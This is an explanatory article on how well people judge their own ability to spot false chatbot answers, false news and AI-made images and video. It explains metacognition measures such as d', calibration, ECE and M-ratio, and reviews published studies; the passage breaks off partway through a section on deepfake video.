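# How accurately people judge their own ability to spot false AI answers

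## What does it mean to judge your own detection ability accurately?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write fluently whether or not what they write is true. Fluent statements that are false or unsupported are called hallucinations, and people do most of the work of catching them. Readers do it when they decide whether to believe an answer. Paid judges do it for the companies that build the models when they decide whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better, and their ratings help train and score later models. Viewers face a related task with deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that pass for real recordings.

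People's skill at spotting false AI answers is different from their ability to tell when they have succeeded, which depends on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. A person can have one without the other, as experimenters noticed long before chatbots existed. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, quote an early experimenter, Henmon, who found a positive correlation between confidence and accuracy but still concluded that "the degree of confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy."

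### A reader and 100 answers

Suppose a reader checks 100 chatbot answers, of which 70 are correct and 30 are false. The reader marks each one "true" or "false" and adds a percentage for how sure they are of that particular mark. This percentage is their item confidence, and over the 100 answers it averages 85%. The marks come out like this:

| | Reader says "true" | Reader says "false" |
|---|---|---|
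| 70 correct answers | 63 | 7 |
| 30 false answers | 18 | 12 |

Real experiments are much like this invented case. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people mark answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers recorded people's accuracy, their confidence and how often they accepted the answers.

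The reader classifies 63 + 12 = 75 of the 100 answers correctly. Detection accuracy, the share of all items that a person classifies correctly, is 75%. The reader's mean confidence is 85%, which exceeds their accuracy by 10 percentage points. This excess is called overconfidence. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the reader accepts, 63/70 or 0.9. The false acceptance rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of false answers that the reader accepts, 18/30 or 0.6.

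An accuracy of 75% is only 5 points better than the 70% a reader would score by accepting every answer without looking. Accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are false. If the reader's acceptance rates for correct and false answers stay fixed, accuracy drops to 65% when half of the answers are false and to 55% when 70 of the 100 are false. If confidence stayed at 85% throughout, overconfidence would rise from 10 points to 20 and then 30, although the reader's ability to tell correct answers from false ones hadn't changed. Overconfidence therefore depends on the set of items as well as the person, and two studies with different shares of false items can report very different figures for equally able people.

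Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, offers a measure of skill that does not move with the mix. Imagine that each answer strikes the reader as more or less plausible. Correct answers strike the reader as more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reader says "true" to everything above some threshold. If plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is

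d' = z(true acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Here d' is z(0.9) − z(0.6), or 1.28 − 0.25, about 1.03. A d' of zero means that the reader cannot tell correct answers from false ones at all.

The reader's threshold for answering "true" is a separate matter. It reflects response bias, the tendency to say "true" or "false" regardless of the item. Researchers usually measure this bias with the criterion c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. For this reader c is about −0.77, a marked lean towards "true". The lean also appears in the totals, since the reader accepts 81 answers when only 70 are correct. Correcting that count for the reader's errors requires both acceptance rates.

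Leaning towards "true" improves this reader's accuracy because most of the answers are correct. On this mix, no other threshold would give the reader even one more right judgment. A reader with the same d' and no lean would accept about 70% of the correct answers and 30% of the false ones, and would be right only about 70 times. But the leaning reader accepts 18 false answers, while the unbiased reader would accept about nine. Whether the lean is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false answer does, which neither d' nor accuracy measures.

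### Knowing how often, and knowing which

So far this section has considered only the reader's average confidence. Suppose the reader was 95% sure of 50 judgments and got 40 of them right, and was 75% sure of the other 50 and got 35 right. Two properties of these numbers matter.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a person is well calibrated, about 80% of the judgments they make with 80% confidence are right. A reader who is right 80% of the time when 95% confident, and 70% of the time when 75% confident, is badly calibrated at the top of the scale and only slightly off lower down. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence in each judgment separates their right judgments from their wrong ones. This reader's sensitivity is weak, because their accuracy is only ten percentage points higher at 95% confidence than at 75%.

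A person's confidence ratings can have calibration without sensitivity, or the reverse. Someone who gets 75 of 100 judgments right and says "75%" every time is perfectly calibrated on average, but their ratings don't show which judgments are more likely to be wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the reverse case, a participant who reports 100% confidence whenever they are right and 99% whenever they are wrong. That participant is far too confident about every error, but anyone who knew the pattern could use the ratings to find all the errors. Calibration matters for deciding how much checking a batch of answers needs, while sensitivity matters for deciding which answers to check.

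The 100-and-99 participant is a useful fiction, but a real reader with a d' of 1.03 is unlikely to resemble them. Someone who could tell so clearly which of their judgments were wrong would normally have judged differently in the first place. Servajean and Servajean argue that skill at the task limits the information available for rating confidence, except for information that arrives between the judgment and the rating. Fleming and Lau consider the extreme case of a person who performs at chance. Half of that person's answers are right, but only by luck, so introspection could not distinguish them from the wrong ones. Low metacognitive sensitivity in someone who cannot do the task is therefore not evidence of a special failure of self-knowledge.

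### The measures, and what each leaves out

The Brier score is the average of (f − o)², where f is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a right judgment and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Fleming and Lau set out a standard way to split it:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution.

Outcome variance is accuracy times one minus accuracy. Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, and resolution is the average squared gap between accuracy at each level and overall accuracy. For the reader of the 100 answers, the Brier score is 0.1875 + 0.0125 − 0.0025 = 0.1975. Someone with the same accuracy who says "85%" every time gets the same score, 0.1875 + 0.01 − 0 = 0.1975, despite having no insight into their errors, while the first reader has a little. Outcome variance also has nothing to do with self-knowledge.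 It shrinks as the task gets easier, so people who face easy items get better Brier scores for that reason alone.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy instead of the squared gap. The analyst sorts judgments into bins by confidence, usually ten, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of judgments. The reader's judgments are split equally between two bins with gaps of 0.15 and 0.05, so the reader's ECE is 0.10. ECE doesn't measure sensitivity. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is near zero. Model B reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Model B has the worse ECE, but only its confidence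 helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

ECE also has a practical weakness because it needs judgments in every bin. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked language models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of the replies, leaving most bins sparse or empty. A person who only says 80, 90 or 100 would create the same problem.

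The area under the type-2 ROC curve measures sensitivity. ("Type 1" refers to judgments about the world, "type 2" to judgments about one's own judgments.) Each point on the curve corresponds to a cutoff on the confidence scale, above which judgments count as high confidence. The point plots the share of right judgments above the cutoff against the share of wrong judgments above it. In the reader's case, 40 of the 75 right judgments and 10 of the 25 wrong ones are above the cutoff. The area under the full curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right judgment was made with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The reader's area is 0.57. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence does not distinguish right judgments from wrong ones, and 1 would mean that it separates them perfectly.

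This area is blind to calibration by design. The participant who gives 99% to every error gets a perfect 1. The table puts four people side by side, each of them right 75 times in 100:

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Type-2 ROC area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on half, 75% on half (the reader) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.57 |
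| Always 85% | 10 | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.50 |
| Always 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| 100% when right, 99% when wrong | 25 | 0.25 | 0.245 | 1.00 |

Of the four people, the one who says "75%" to everything scores best on both ECE and the Brier score, and the only one who could identify the mistakes scores worst.

A less obvious problem with the type-2 area is that it varies with task difficulty. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on six large datasets and found that this one rose steeply as tasks got easier, by more than two standard deviations from the hardest condition to the easiest. It also rose, though much less, when people tended to give higher confidence ratings, which in theory should not affect it. If people seem more self-aware about crude fakes than about subtle ones, the difference in difficulty may be the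 only reason.

Meta-d' is an attempt to deal with this. It is the d' that an ideal observer, one who used all the available evidence when rating confidence, would have needed to produce the observed confidence ratings. Because meta-d' is in the same units as d', it can be divided by d' to give the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency. Suppose a second reader also has a d' of 1.03, but gives the confidence ratings that an ideal observer with a d' of only 0.72 would give. The M-ratio is then 0.7, which on Fleming and Lau's interpretation means that 30% of the evidence behind the judgments was lost when the reader rated confidence.

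For comparing people on tasks of unequal difficulty this is much the better tool, and Rahnev found only a slight dependence on difficulty. It has several drawbacks all the same:

- It is silent about calibration.
- It becomes erratic when d' is close to zero, because the ratio then divides by almost nothing. People who try to spot machine-made content are often in exactly that position.
- It needs a lot of data. Rahnev recommends at least 100 judgments per person for studies that compare individuals. Even with 400, M-ratios from different days agreed poorly, with a reliability of 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect.
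- It needs a task with two options. A reader who says "true" or "false" qualifies, but someone who writes free answers does not. Cacioli had used the M-ratio on free answers in an earlier version of the same paper and had to replace it, since the arithmetic pinned it near 1 whatever the data.

A paper may not use the measure it names. The formula that Dai and Wang print for meta-d' takes the z value for right judgments held with high confidence and subtracts the z value for wrong ones. Fleming and Lau call this quantity type-2 d' and advise against it because it assumes bell curves of equal width, which signal detection theory rules out in this case. They also warn against using the correlation between confidence and accuracy. It is popular because it is easy to compute, but a person's general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings distorts it.

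### Being sure of an answer, and being sure of oneself

All of these measures are based on item confidence. Many studies instead measure general confidence, which is how good people believe they are at detection or at judging overall, but the questions they use are not interchangeable.

People can judge their own ability by estimating their total score after a test or by ranking themselves against others. In *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of probability judgments, participants estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and then which percentile they had reached. They also placed themselves in one of four quarters, because some people find percentiles hard to grasp even when they are carefully explained.

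Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, define overestimation as thinking your score is higher than it is, and overplacement as thinking you stand higher relative to others than you do. In the example of the 100 answers, suppose the reader guesses afterwards that they judged 80 correctly and that other readers averaged 85. The true figure is 75 in both cases, so the reader has overestimated their score by 5. Overplacement is the reader's believed lead over others minus their real lead: (80 − 85) − (75 − 75) = −5. The negative result means that the reader is underconfident about their rank, even though they are overconfident about their score. Their item confidence was 10 points too high, twice the error in their estimate of the total.

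Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score, out of 10 | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Estimated own score | 8.64 | 5.93 | 1.50 |
| Overestimation | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
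| Overplacement | 0.48 | 0.04 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but mistakenly thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation (rating your own score too high) and overplacement (rating yourself too high relative to others) had a correlation of −0.64.

Moore and Healy explain why people overestimate their scores on hard quizzes but underestimate their rank, without assuming that people are vain. Before a quiz, people expected to score a little over 5. Afterwards they had only an imperfect idea of how they had done, so a sensible estimate lay between their expectation and that impression. After a hard quiz, they therefore overestimated their own scores. They knew even less about other people's scores, so they kept those estimates closer to their original expectation and guessed that others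 had done better than they had. If telling false AI answers from correct ones is harder than people expect, the same reasoning predicts that they will overestimate their scores and underestimate their rank. A survey in which most people rate themselves below average at detection would then not be evidence that they are modest about how many false answers they catch.

Moore and Healy also criticize item confidence because, on a question with two options, being too sure of an answer is both an overestimate of one's performance and an excess of certainty about a fact, and the data cannot separate the two. Estimates of a total score partly avoid this problem but have another limitation, which Fleming and Lau illustrate with people who rate their memory from 1 to 10. A single rating that is too high may come from a habit of giving high ratings or from a real failure to notice one's errors, and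 one number per person is not enough to tell which. The Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the worst performers overrate themselves most, rests on ratings of this kind. Researchers also cannot safely treat general confidence as a fixed trait that they can measure on one task and apply to the next. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2025) looked for stable overconfidence across tasks, times and measures and found mixed evidence.

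### Is it true, and did a machine make it?

The last distinction is between judging whether a claim is true and judging whether a machine wrote it. When a study has participants sort items into "real" and "fake", they could be judging either. For example, a participant who labels an accurate news report written by a language model "fake" is right if the researcher is scoring origin and wrong if the researcher is scoring truth.

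In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) separate judgments of origin from judgments of legitimacy. People rated each news fragment on two sliders, one from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and the other from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". Across 2,318 judgments, ratings of origin barely differed between human-written and machine-written fragments, and the researchers conclude that people cannot tell the two apart. The evidence for this is limited because about 98% of the fragments were machine-made. If judgments were spread evenly over the fragments, only about fifty judgments were of human-written text.

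The skewed mix also makes another of their results harder to interpret. People who called themselves familiar with fake news were more accurate about both origin (a correlation of 0.35) and authenticity (0.29). This might reflect one underlying skill, but when nearly all the items are machine-made, a person can also score well on origin by tending to answer "machine". Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this response bias from skill.

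*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) summarises an experiment by Spitale and colleagues that gives better evidence that spotting false text and spotting AI text are separate abilities. The same 697 people judged whether tweets were true and whether a person or GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had written them. They were good at judging truth, scoring 0.92 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3, but they could not distinguish GPT-3's tweets from those of real users.

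It makes sense that skill at judging whether a text is true should not carry over to judging whether AI wrote it, because the useful evidence differs. People judge truth by comparing a claim with what they know or can look up. They can judge origin only from the style and the circumstances in which the text appeared, so knowing the subject helps little. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 60 students on a master's-level teaching course tried to tell machine-written school essays from human ones. They were right 49.9% of the time, though they might still have graded the essays well.

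Suspecting that a machine wrote something can help people spot falsehoods, but only where machine-written items are false more often than the rest. It doesn't help with the 100 chatbot answers, because a perfect detector of machine writing would label all 100 "machine" without distinguishing the 30 false ones. With deepfakes, whether a machine made something and whether it is false are more closely related. A video that passes for a recording implies that the event took place in front of a camera, and showing that a machine made the video refutes that claim. The two questions still differ, since a genuine photograph can carry a false caption. When a questionnaire asks people how good they are at spotting "fake content", those thinking of false claims and those thinking of synthetic images answer on the same scale.

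## Are people who feel confident about spotting false news better at it?

Psychologists have studied false news for longer than false chatbot answers, and much of what they know about confidence in judging truth comes from research on news. Participants usually read a mix of true headlines and ones that fact-checkers have found to be false, and rate how accurate each is. Some experimenters also ask participants how sure they are of each judgment, or how good they think they are at the task overall.

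People's confidence can only track their skill at spotting false news if they have some skill. Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, and they rated true news as more accurate in 298 of the 303 results. People are much worse at catching liars, where they score no better than chance. Pfänder and Altay suggest that people do better with news because it gives them better cues. False news tends to be more slanted, surprising and sensational than true news, and the outlets that people trust least publish more of it.

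Participants also leaned towards disbelief, rating false news more accurately than true news by 0.32 standard deviations. This lean was 0.58 for news that favoured the other political side, and there was no clear lean for news that favoured their own. The gap between ratings of true and false news was about the same in both cases, so politics changed how much people believed more than how well they told true from false. Fact-checkers had picked out all the false items, and these may be easier to spot than false claims that nobody thought worth checking.

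People can still make many mistakes when the average difference is large. In *The Ability to “Distill the Truth”*, Assenza and Cardaci (2022) asked 2,413 Americans whether each of 20 headlines, half of them false, was accurate. Participants judged 62% of the headlines correctly, and nearly a quarter of people got fewer than half right. Overall, participants accepted about 63% of the accurate headlines and 38% of the inaccurate ones, for a d' of roughly 0.6. The invented reader of 100 chatbot answers did better, with a d' of 1.03.

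### Rating oneself against other Americans

*Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility* (Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence that people misjudge their ability to spot false news. The researchers ran two large surveys with the polling company YouGov during and after the 2018 US midterm elections. Each participant rated the accuracy of 12 headlines, formatted as Facebook posts, on a four-point scale. Eight came from mainstream outlets and four were false, with equal numbers favouring each party. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating of the false headlines from their average rating of the mainstream ones, and ranked everyone by the result.

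Participants then rated themselves on a scale from 1 (worse than 99% of people) to 100 (better than 99%). They rated both their general ability to recognise made-up news, compared with other Americans, and their performance in the study, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

The average participant rated themselves in the 69th percentile for spotting false news, and fewer than 12% placed themselves below the middle. Overall, 73% rated themselves above their actual rank, and the average overrating across all participants was about 22 percentiles. Most of that figure follows from the average self-rating alone, because actual ranks must average about 50. The correlation between self-ratings and actual ranks is more informative. It was 0.08 in one survey and 0.10 in the other, so a person's self-rating was almost no help in predicting their skill.

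Both measures were rough, which weakens any correlation between them. A score based on twelve headlines is noisy, and Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023) add, in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, that one or two questions about rank may understate how well people know their own ability. They put the usual correlation between self-rated and measured ability at about 0.3 across many domains.

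Lyons and colleagues defined overconfidence as a person's claimed percentile minus their actual one, and linked it to worse news habits. Some participants let YouGov record their web browsing. In the survey with more browsing records, about 6.5% of these participants visited at least one site known for false news after the survey. People near the top of the overconfidence range were about 6 percentage points more likely to do so than people near the bottom, but no more likely to visit mainstream news sites. The link did not appear in the other survey, which had browsing records for only 767 people. In both surveys, overconfident participants also said they were more willing to like or share the false headlines, especially those that suited their party.

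None of this shows that overconfidence makes people visit or share false news. Lyons and colleagues point out that seeing a lot of false news might instead distort people's sense of how well they recognise it. Also, when overconfidence is measured as self-rating minus skill, people can score high just by being bad at the task, and people who cannot recognise false news will probably share more of it however they rate their ability.

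To separate self-rated ability from actual ability, the researchers entered both as predictors of visits to false-news sites. Only actual ability was a statistically significant predictor, although the two estimates were similar in size. Among people of equal skill, those who rated themselves higher were more willing to share false stories. But they did not favour false stories over mainstream ones, so they may have been more willing to share news of any kind.

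Whether people overrate themselves also depends on what they are asked. Before the participants in Assenza and Cardaci's experiment saw any headlines, 83% called themselves good or very good at identifying false or misleading news, and only 38% of that group thought the same of other Americans. After ten headlines, the researchers asked them how many they had marked correctly. 41% guessed too high, 44% guessed too low and 15% were exactly right. The average guess and the average score were both about 6.2 out of ten, so as a group they did not overestimate their scores. Individually they were still poor judges, since those who guessed wrong missed by 2.3 points on average.

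Moore and Healy's explanation of misjudged ranks, based on task difficulty, does not fit this pattern well. On their quizzes of medium difficulty, people on average correctly judged both their own scores and how they compared with others. But they were comparing themselves with someone who had taken the same quiz. People who rate themselves against "other Americans" may picture someone more gullible than the average participant.

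### Sure of the headline, or sure of oneself

Self-ratings like these measure general confidence. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) suspected that item confidence, meaning confidence in a particular judgment, would relate differently to accuracy. Earlier studies could not settle this because they differed in their headlines, participants and dates as well as in the kind of confidence they measured, so the researchers measured both kinds in the same people. They ran the experiment twice, with 503 people from the survey platform Lucid and 498 from Prolific, another survey platform. Participants judged whether each of 20 headlines was true or false and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7. Half of the headlines were false.

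To measure general confidence, the researchers used a task unrelated to news or politics. They showed participants six very blurred images, had them choose between two descriptions of each, and asked how many they thought they had got right. In the Lucid sample, these estimates had no relation to actual scores (a correlation of −0.02), as intended. A high estimate reflects a tendency to trust one's own judgment even with very little information.

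The measure of skill was how much more often people accepted true headlines than false ones. The table gives the change in that difference for each extra standard deviation of confidence.

| | Lucid sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Item confidence | 9.6 points wider | 13.3 points wider |
| General confidence | 6.6 points narrower | 1.6 points narrower (not statistically significant) |

In both samples, people told true headlines from false ones more accurately when they felt sure of the particular judgment. Any scheme that gives extra weight to confident ratings depends on this kind of relationship. But people with high general confidence were worse at the task in the Lucid sample and no better in the Prolific one.

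There is good evidence that general confidence is a poor guide to skill, but much less evidence that confident people are worse at spotting false news. Banerjee and colleagues also gave participants the self-rating questions from the YouGov surveys. In the Lucid sample, higher self-ratings again went with poorer judgment, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). In the much larger surveys by Lyons and colleagues, people who rated themselves higher were very slightly better (correlations of 0.08 and 0.10). Poor judgment in those surveys went with overconfidence, which is how far people's self-ratings exceed their skill. Low skill therefore raises overconfidence by definition, so this result doesn't show that confident people are worse at spotting false news.

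In the Lucid sample, item confidence also helped mainly with true headlines. Each extra standard deviation of confidence raised acceptance of true headlines by 9.0 points, which leaves less than one point of the 9.6 for false headlines. People who felt sure about a false headline therefore accepted it about as often as people who felt unsure. A confident "true" was still more likely to be correct than a hesitant one, because confident people accepted more of the true headlines. The result for false headlines matters most to someone whose job is to catch errors. Banerjee and colleagues describe that result as variable, and in the Prolific sample confidence did help with false headlines.

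### Six months of political news

Even if people's confidence in their judgment of each item is related to their accuracy, the relationship may be weaker than it could be. The M-ratio measures this shortfall, and an ideal observer scores 1. Geers, Fischer and colleagues (2024) estimated it in *The political (a)symmetry of metacognitive insight into detecting misinformation*, using a survey that followed 1,191 Americans through 12 waves in 2019.

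In the survey described by Dolan (2024) in *Conservatives exhibit greater metacognitive inefficiency, study finds*, every two weeks researchers picked 20 political stories that had spread widely on social media, half true and half false, and summarised each in a short statement. Participants judged whether each statement was true and then rated their confidence. A participant who completed every round would have judged 240 statements, far more than in most studies of news.

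Geers and colleagues estimated a 99.9% probability that the average M-ratio for political news lay between 0.9 and 1.1, the range they had decided beforehand to treat as equivalent to the ideal of 1. They had expected people to fall short of that ideal. They found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans overall, and insight did not decline steadily towards the political extremes.

Even with an M-ratio of 1, confidence may be only a modest guide to accuracy, because the ratio is relative to skill, and these participants were only moderately good at telling true statements from false ones. An ideal observer with a d' of 1 and no bias towards either answer has a type-2 ROC area of about 0.66, so a right judgment would have higher confidence than a wrong one only about two times in three. People with an M-ratio of 1 can also be far too confident in all their judgments.

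Geers and colleagues also found a political difference that the average doesn't show. They called a statement discordant for a participant if it was true but favoured the other party, or false but favoured the participant's own. Crowdworkers from both parties determined which party a statement favoured by rating how it would affect their feelings about each side if it were true. Participants on the left and the right were both worse at judging discordant statements than concordant ones, where the truth suited their side. Among Republicans and conservatives, the M-ratio was also lower for discordant statements, meaning that their confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy than their skill on those statements would predict.

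This result appeared in 11 of the 12 versions of the analysis. The exception used the difference between meta-d' and d' instead of their ratio. The ratio is less stable when d' is low, and d' was lower for conservatives than for liberals, and lower for everyone on discordant statements. Geers and colleagues estimated the ratios for whole groups, which makes them steadier than individual ones. A second analysis of differences, which considered only which side a statement favoured and not whether it was true, did show the weakness among conservatives. Some of the effect could still come from the measure. The survey covered only viral political stories in one country, and just 27% of participants completed all 12 waves.

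Dobbs and colleagues provide evidence against taking this result to mean that Republicans are generally less aware of their mistakes. They had 500 Democrats and Republicans judge 140 headlines and rate their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 4. Democrats were better at telling true from false, but both parties had good insight into their own judgments. Most of the false headlines (54 of 70) favoured Republicans, so the researchers repeated the analysis with 64 headlines balanced evenly between the parties. On these, Republicans had slightly higher M-ratios than Democrats. The analysis grouped welcome and unwelcome headlines together, so its results are compatible with a conservative weakness on unwelcome news.

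### When confidence does not follow accuracy

Guigon, Villeval and Dreher (2024) found in *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news* that people's confidence in their judgment of a news item barely predicted whether they were right. They gave 258 French students 48 short news items each about ecology, democracy and social justice. One item reported a 4% fall in French greenhouse gas emissions in 2018. The students moved a slider left for "false" or right for "true", and the distance they moved it gave their confidence from 1 to 100. They were right 51.6% of the time. Accuracy was about the same at every level of confidence, and confidence explained only 0.12% of the variation in whether a judgment was right. The students made more than 12,000 judgments, so a shortage of data does not explain the result.

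The choice of items is a more likely explanation for the flat result. Guigon and colleagues wanted to study how confidence affects behaviour separately from accuracy, so they tested items in advance and chose a set that would keep accuracy at chance. The students accepted 64% of the true items and 61% of the false ones, a d' of less than 0.1. This is close to Fleming and Lau's case of a person who performs at chance and has no basis for knowing which answers are right. The result therefore doesn't contradict the findings on ordinary headlines, where people had some skill.

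Although the students' overall accuracy was at chance, that doesn't mean they were guessing, since 94% were right on the easiest item and only 7% on the hardest. Something must have misled the 93% who got the hardest item wrong. Guigon and colleagues found that students were misled by how precise and how controversial an item was. They tended to believe items that were precise and uncontroversial and to disbelieve items that were vague or likely to divide opinion, and their confidence followed the same pattern. But the true and false items did not differ significantly on either feature, so neither helped students tell them apart.

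This fits the explanation that Pfänder and Altay give for people's success with ordinary false news. If people's confidence depends on how strong the cues seem, it will predict accuracy only when the cues are good. The experiment cannot show whether ambiguity alone would have the same effect, because the researchers chose items that were both ambiguous and, on average, impossible to judge. Separating the two would require testing ambiguous items whose cues still lead people to the right answer.

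The confidence scale explains less. On a true-or-false question, nobody should be less than 50% sure of their answer, because they could switch to the other one. Yet the slider went down to 1, and students used the lower half of it. The payment scheme should have discouraged this. For each judgment that counted towards payment, a computer drew a random number from 1 to 100. If the number was higher than the student's stated confidence, the reward depended on a "robot" that was right that percentage of the time, instead of on the student's own judgment. A student who answered 20 could therefore be replaced by a robot that was right only 25% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

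Students who gave low confidence ratings probably meant "barely sure" rather than "probably wrong", which would explain why they appeared underconfident in the lower half of the scale. It would not explain why accuracy failed to rise with confidence, because their surer judgments should still have been right more often, however they read the scale.

Guigon, Geay and Charpentier cite this experiment in *Rethinking misinformation through plausibility estimation and confidence calibration* to argue that people's confidence often doesn't match their accuracy in complex information environments. The experiment shows that this can happen but not how often, because the researchers chose items on which people would perform at chance. Studies of fact-checked headlines may have the opposite bias if their false items are unusually easy to spot. Where chatbot answers fall between these cases depends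 on whether the false ones have features that give them away.

Students in the French experiment were much less likely to want a fact-check when they felt sure of their answer. After judging each item, they chose whether to receive a fact-checking article about it later, and offered part of their payment to have that choice respected. They asked for the article 42% of the time. For items they had judged false, the odds of asking were about six times as high at the lowest confidence as at the highest. The surer they were, the more they would pay not to receive the article. Their confidence had almost nothing to do with whether they were right, so they were about as likely to turn down an article that would have corrected them as one that would have confirmed their answer.

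## Do people know when they cannot tell AI-made media from real?

The French students' confidence was useless because the news items gave them almost no clues. People looking at AI-made pictures now have nearly as few. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports for the research group Epoch AI that US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular image generator, about 71% of the time. For images from models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

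Accuracy varies with the images. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. The players were right 62% of the time and found portraits easier than landscapes. The 165 people in Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) were right 54% of the time, but Pavão deliberately chose difficult images. In all of these tests, people judged whether something was made by AI, not whether it was true.

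People seem at least as confident as they were in 2023 that they can tell AI-made media from real. Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* reports that the share of survey respondents who felt confident of telling the two apart rose from 31% in June 2023 to 42% in September 2025. Conjointly is a market-research firm and its latest survey had only 301 respondents, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The Nation (2026) reports that most Americans in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll were highly confident that they could identify AI-made images and video. The pollsters then showed people two stock headshots and two AI-made ones. Among those aged 18 to 34, who were overwhelmingly confident, 80% identified the AI images only half the time. Four pictures are too few to distinguish skill from luck, so the poll is better evidence of people's confidence than of their skill.

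### How confidence goes out of date

People can become overconfident when AI image generators improve, even if they keep checking images just as carefully. Suppose half of the images a person sees are fake, and the person checks each one for badly drawn hands. If half of the fakes and none of the photographs have bad hands, an image with normal hands is real 67% of the time, because every 100 images include 50 photographs and 25 fakes that pass the check. If a better generator gets the hands wrong in only 5% of fakes, an image with normal hands is real just 51% of the time. A person who is still 67% confident that such an image is real is then overconfident by 16 points.

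In this example, the person's "real" verdicts have become less reliable, but they are still right to say "fake" when they see bad hands. Everyday experience is also unlikely to correct the mistake, because people seldom find out that they fell for a fake, and they remember only the fakes they caught.

In the Australian National University's announcement *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), James Dunn of UNSW Sydney says that people have until now been confident they can spot a fake face, but that faces from the most advanced systems "aren't so easily detectable anymore". The researchers tested 125 people, including 36 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, cite evidence that people who recognise faces well also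 tend to be better at spotting synthetic ones, but add that this advantage does not consistently extend to video.

Razak (2026), in *Distinguishing Human From Machine*, showed 33 high-school art students six artworks by people and six by AI. The students correctly identified 50% of the AI works and about 70% of the human ones. They said they looked for distorted anatomy and overly smooth rendering, but these cues were unreliable for high-quality AI art.

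Ivory and colleagues found that smoothness did help with photographs of faces. They had 172 people judge 40 faces, half of them made by the image generator Adobe Firefly, and then rate how much they had relied on each of eight features. People who said they had relied more on smooth skin were more accurate. Participants relied even more on image quality, which had no clear relation to accuracy. For voices, people tended to take natural-sounding inflection as a sign of a real speaker, but listening for it did not make them more accurate. Those who listened more for breathing did slightly better, but this finding is weak because the researchers tested eight features for each task and one could easily stand out by luck. A cue such as smooth skin can therefore help people spot images from one generator but not from another.

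Newer fakes are not always harder to spot. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Is this real?* that in several earlier experiments, people judged synthetic faces to be real more often than they did photographs. Those faces came from generative adversarial networks, an older technique in which one network makes images and another tries to detect them. Ivory and colleagues did not find this effect with faces from Firefly, which uses a later technique called diffusion. Their participants judged 65% of the faces correctly. Someone who had learned from the older faces that detection was hopeless would now be underconfident. Training can also update the cues people rely on. Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, describes an experiment in which some trained participants reached near-perfect accuracy on AI faces.

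### Confidence in each video, and in the total

Much of the research on deepfake video follows an experiment by Köbis and colleagues (2021), *Fooled twice*. They showed people 16 videos, told them half were real, and asked them to label each one and rate their confidence. To test whether people do badly only because they aren't trying, the researchers offered some participants money for correct answers and told others about the harm deepfakes can do to society. Neither treatment improved accuracy, which was 57.6% overall according to Somoray and Miller (2023) in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*. Participants also overestimated how many videos they had labelled correctly.

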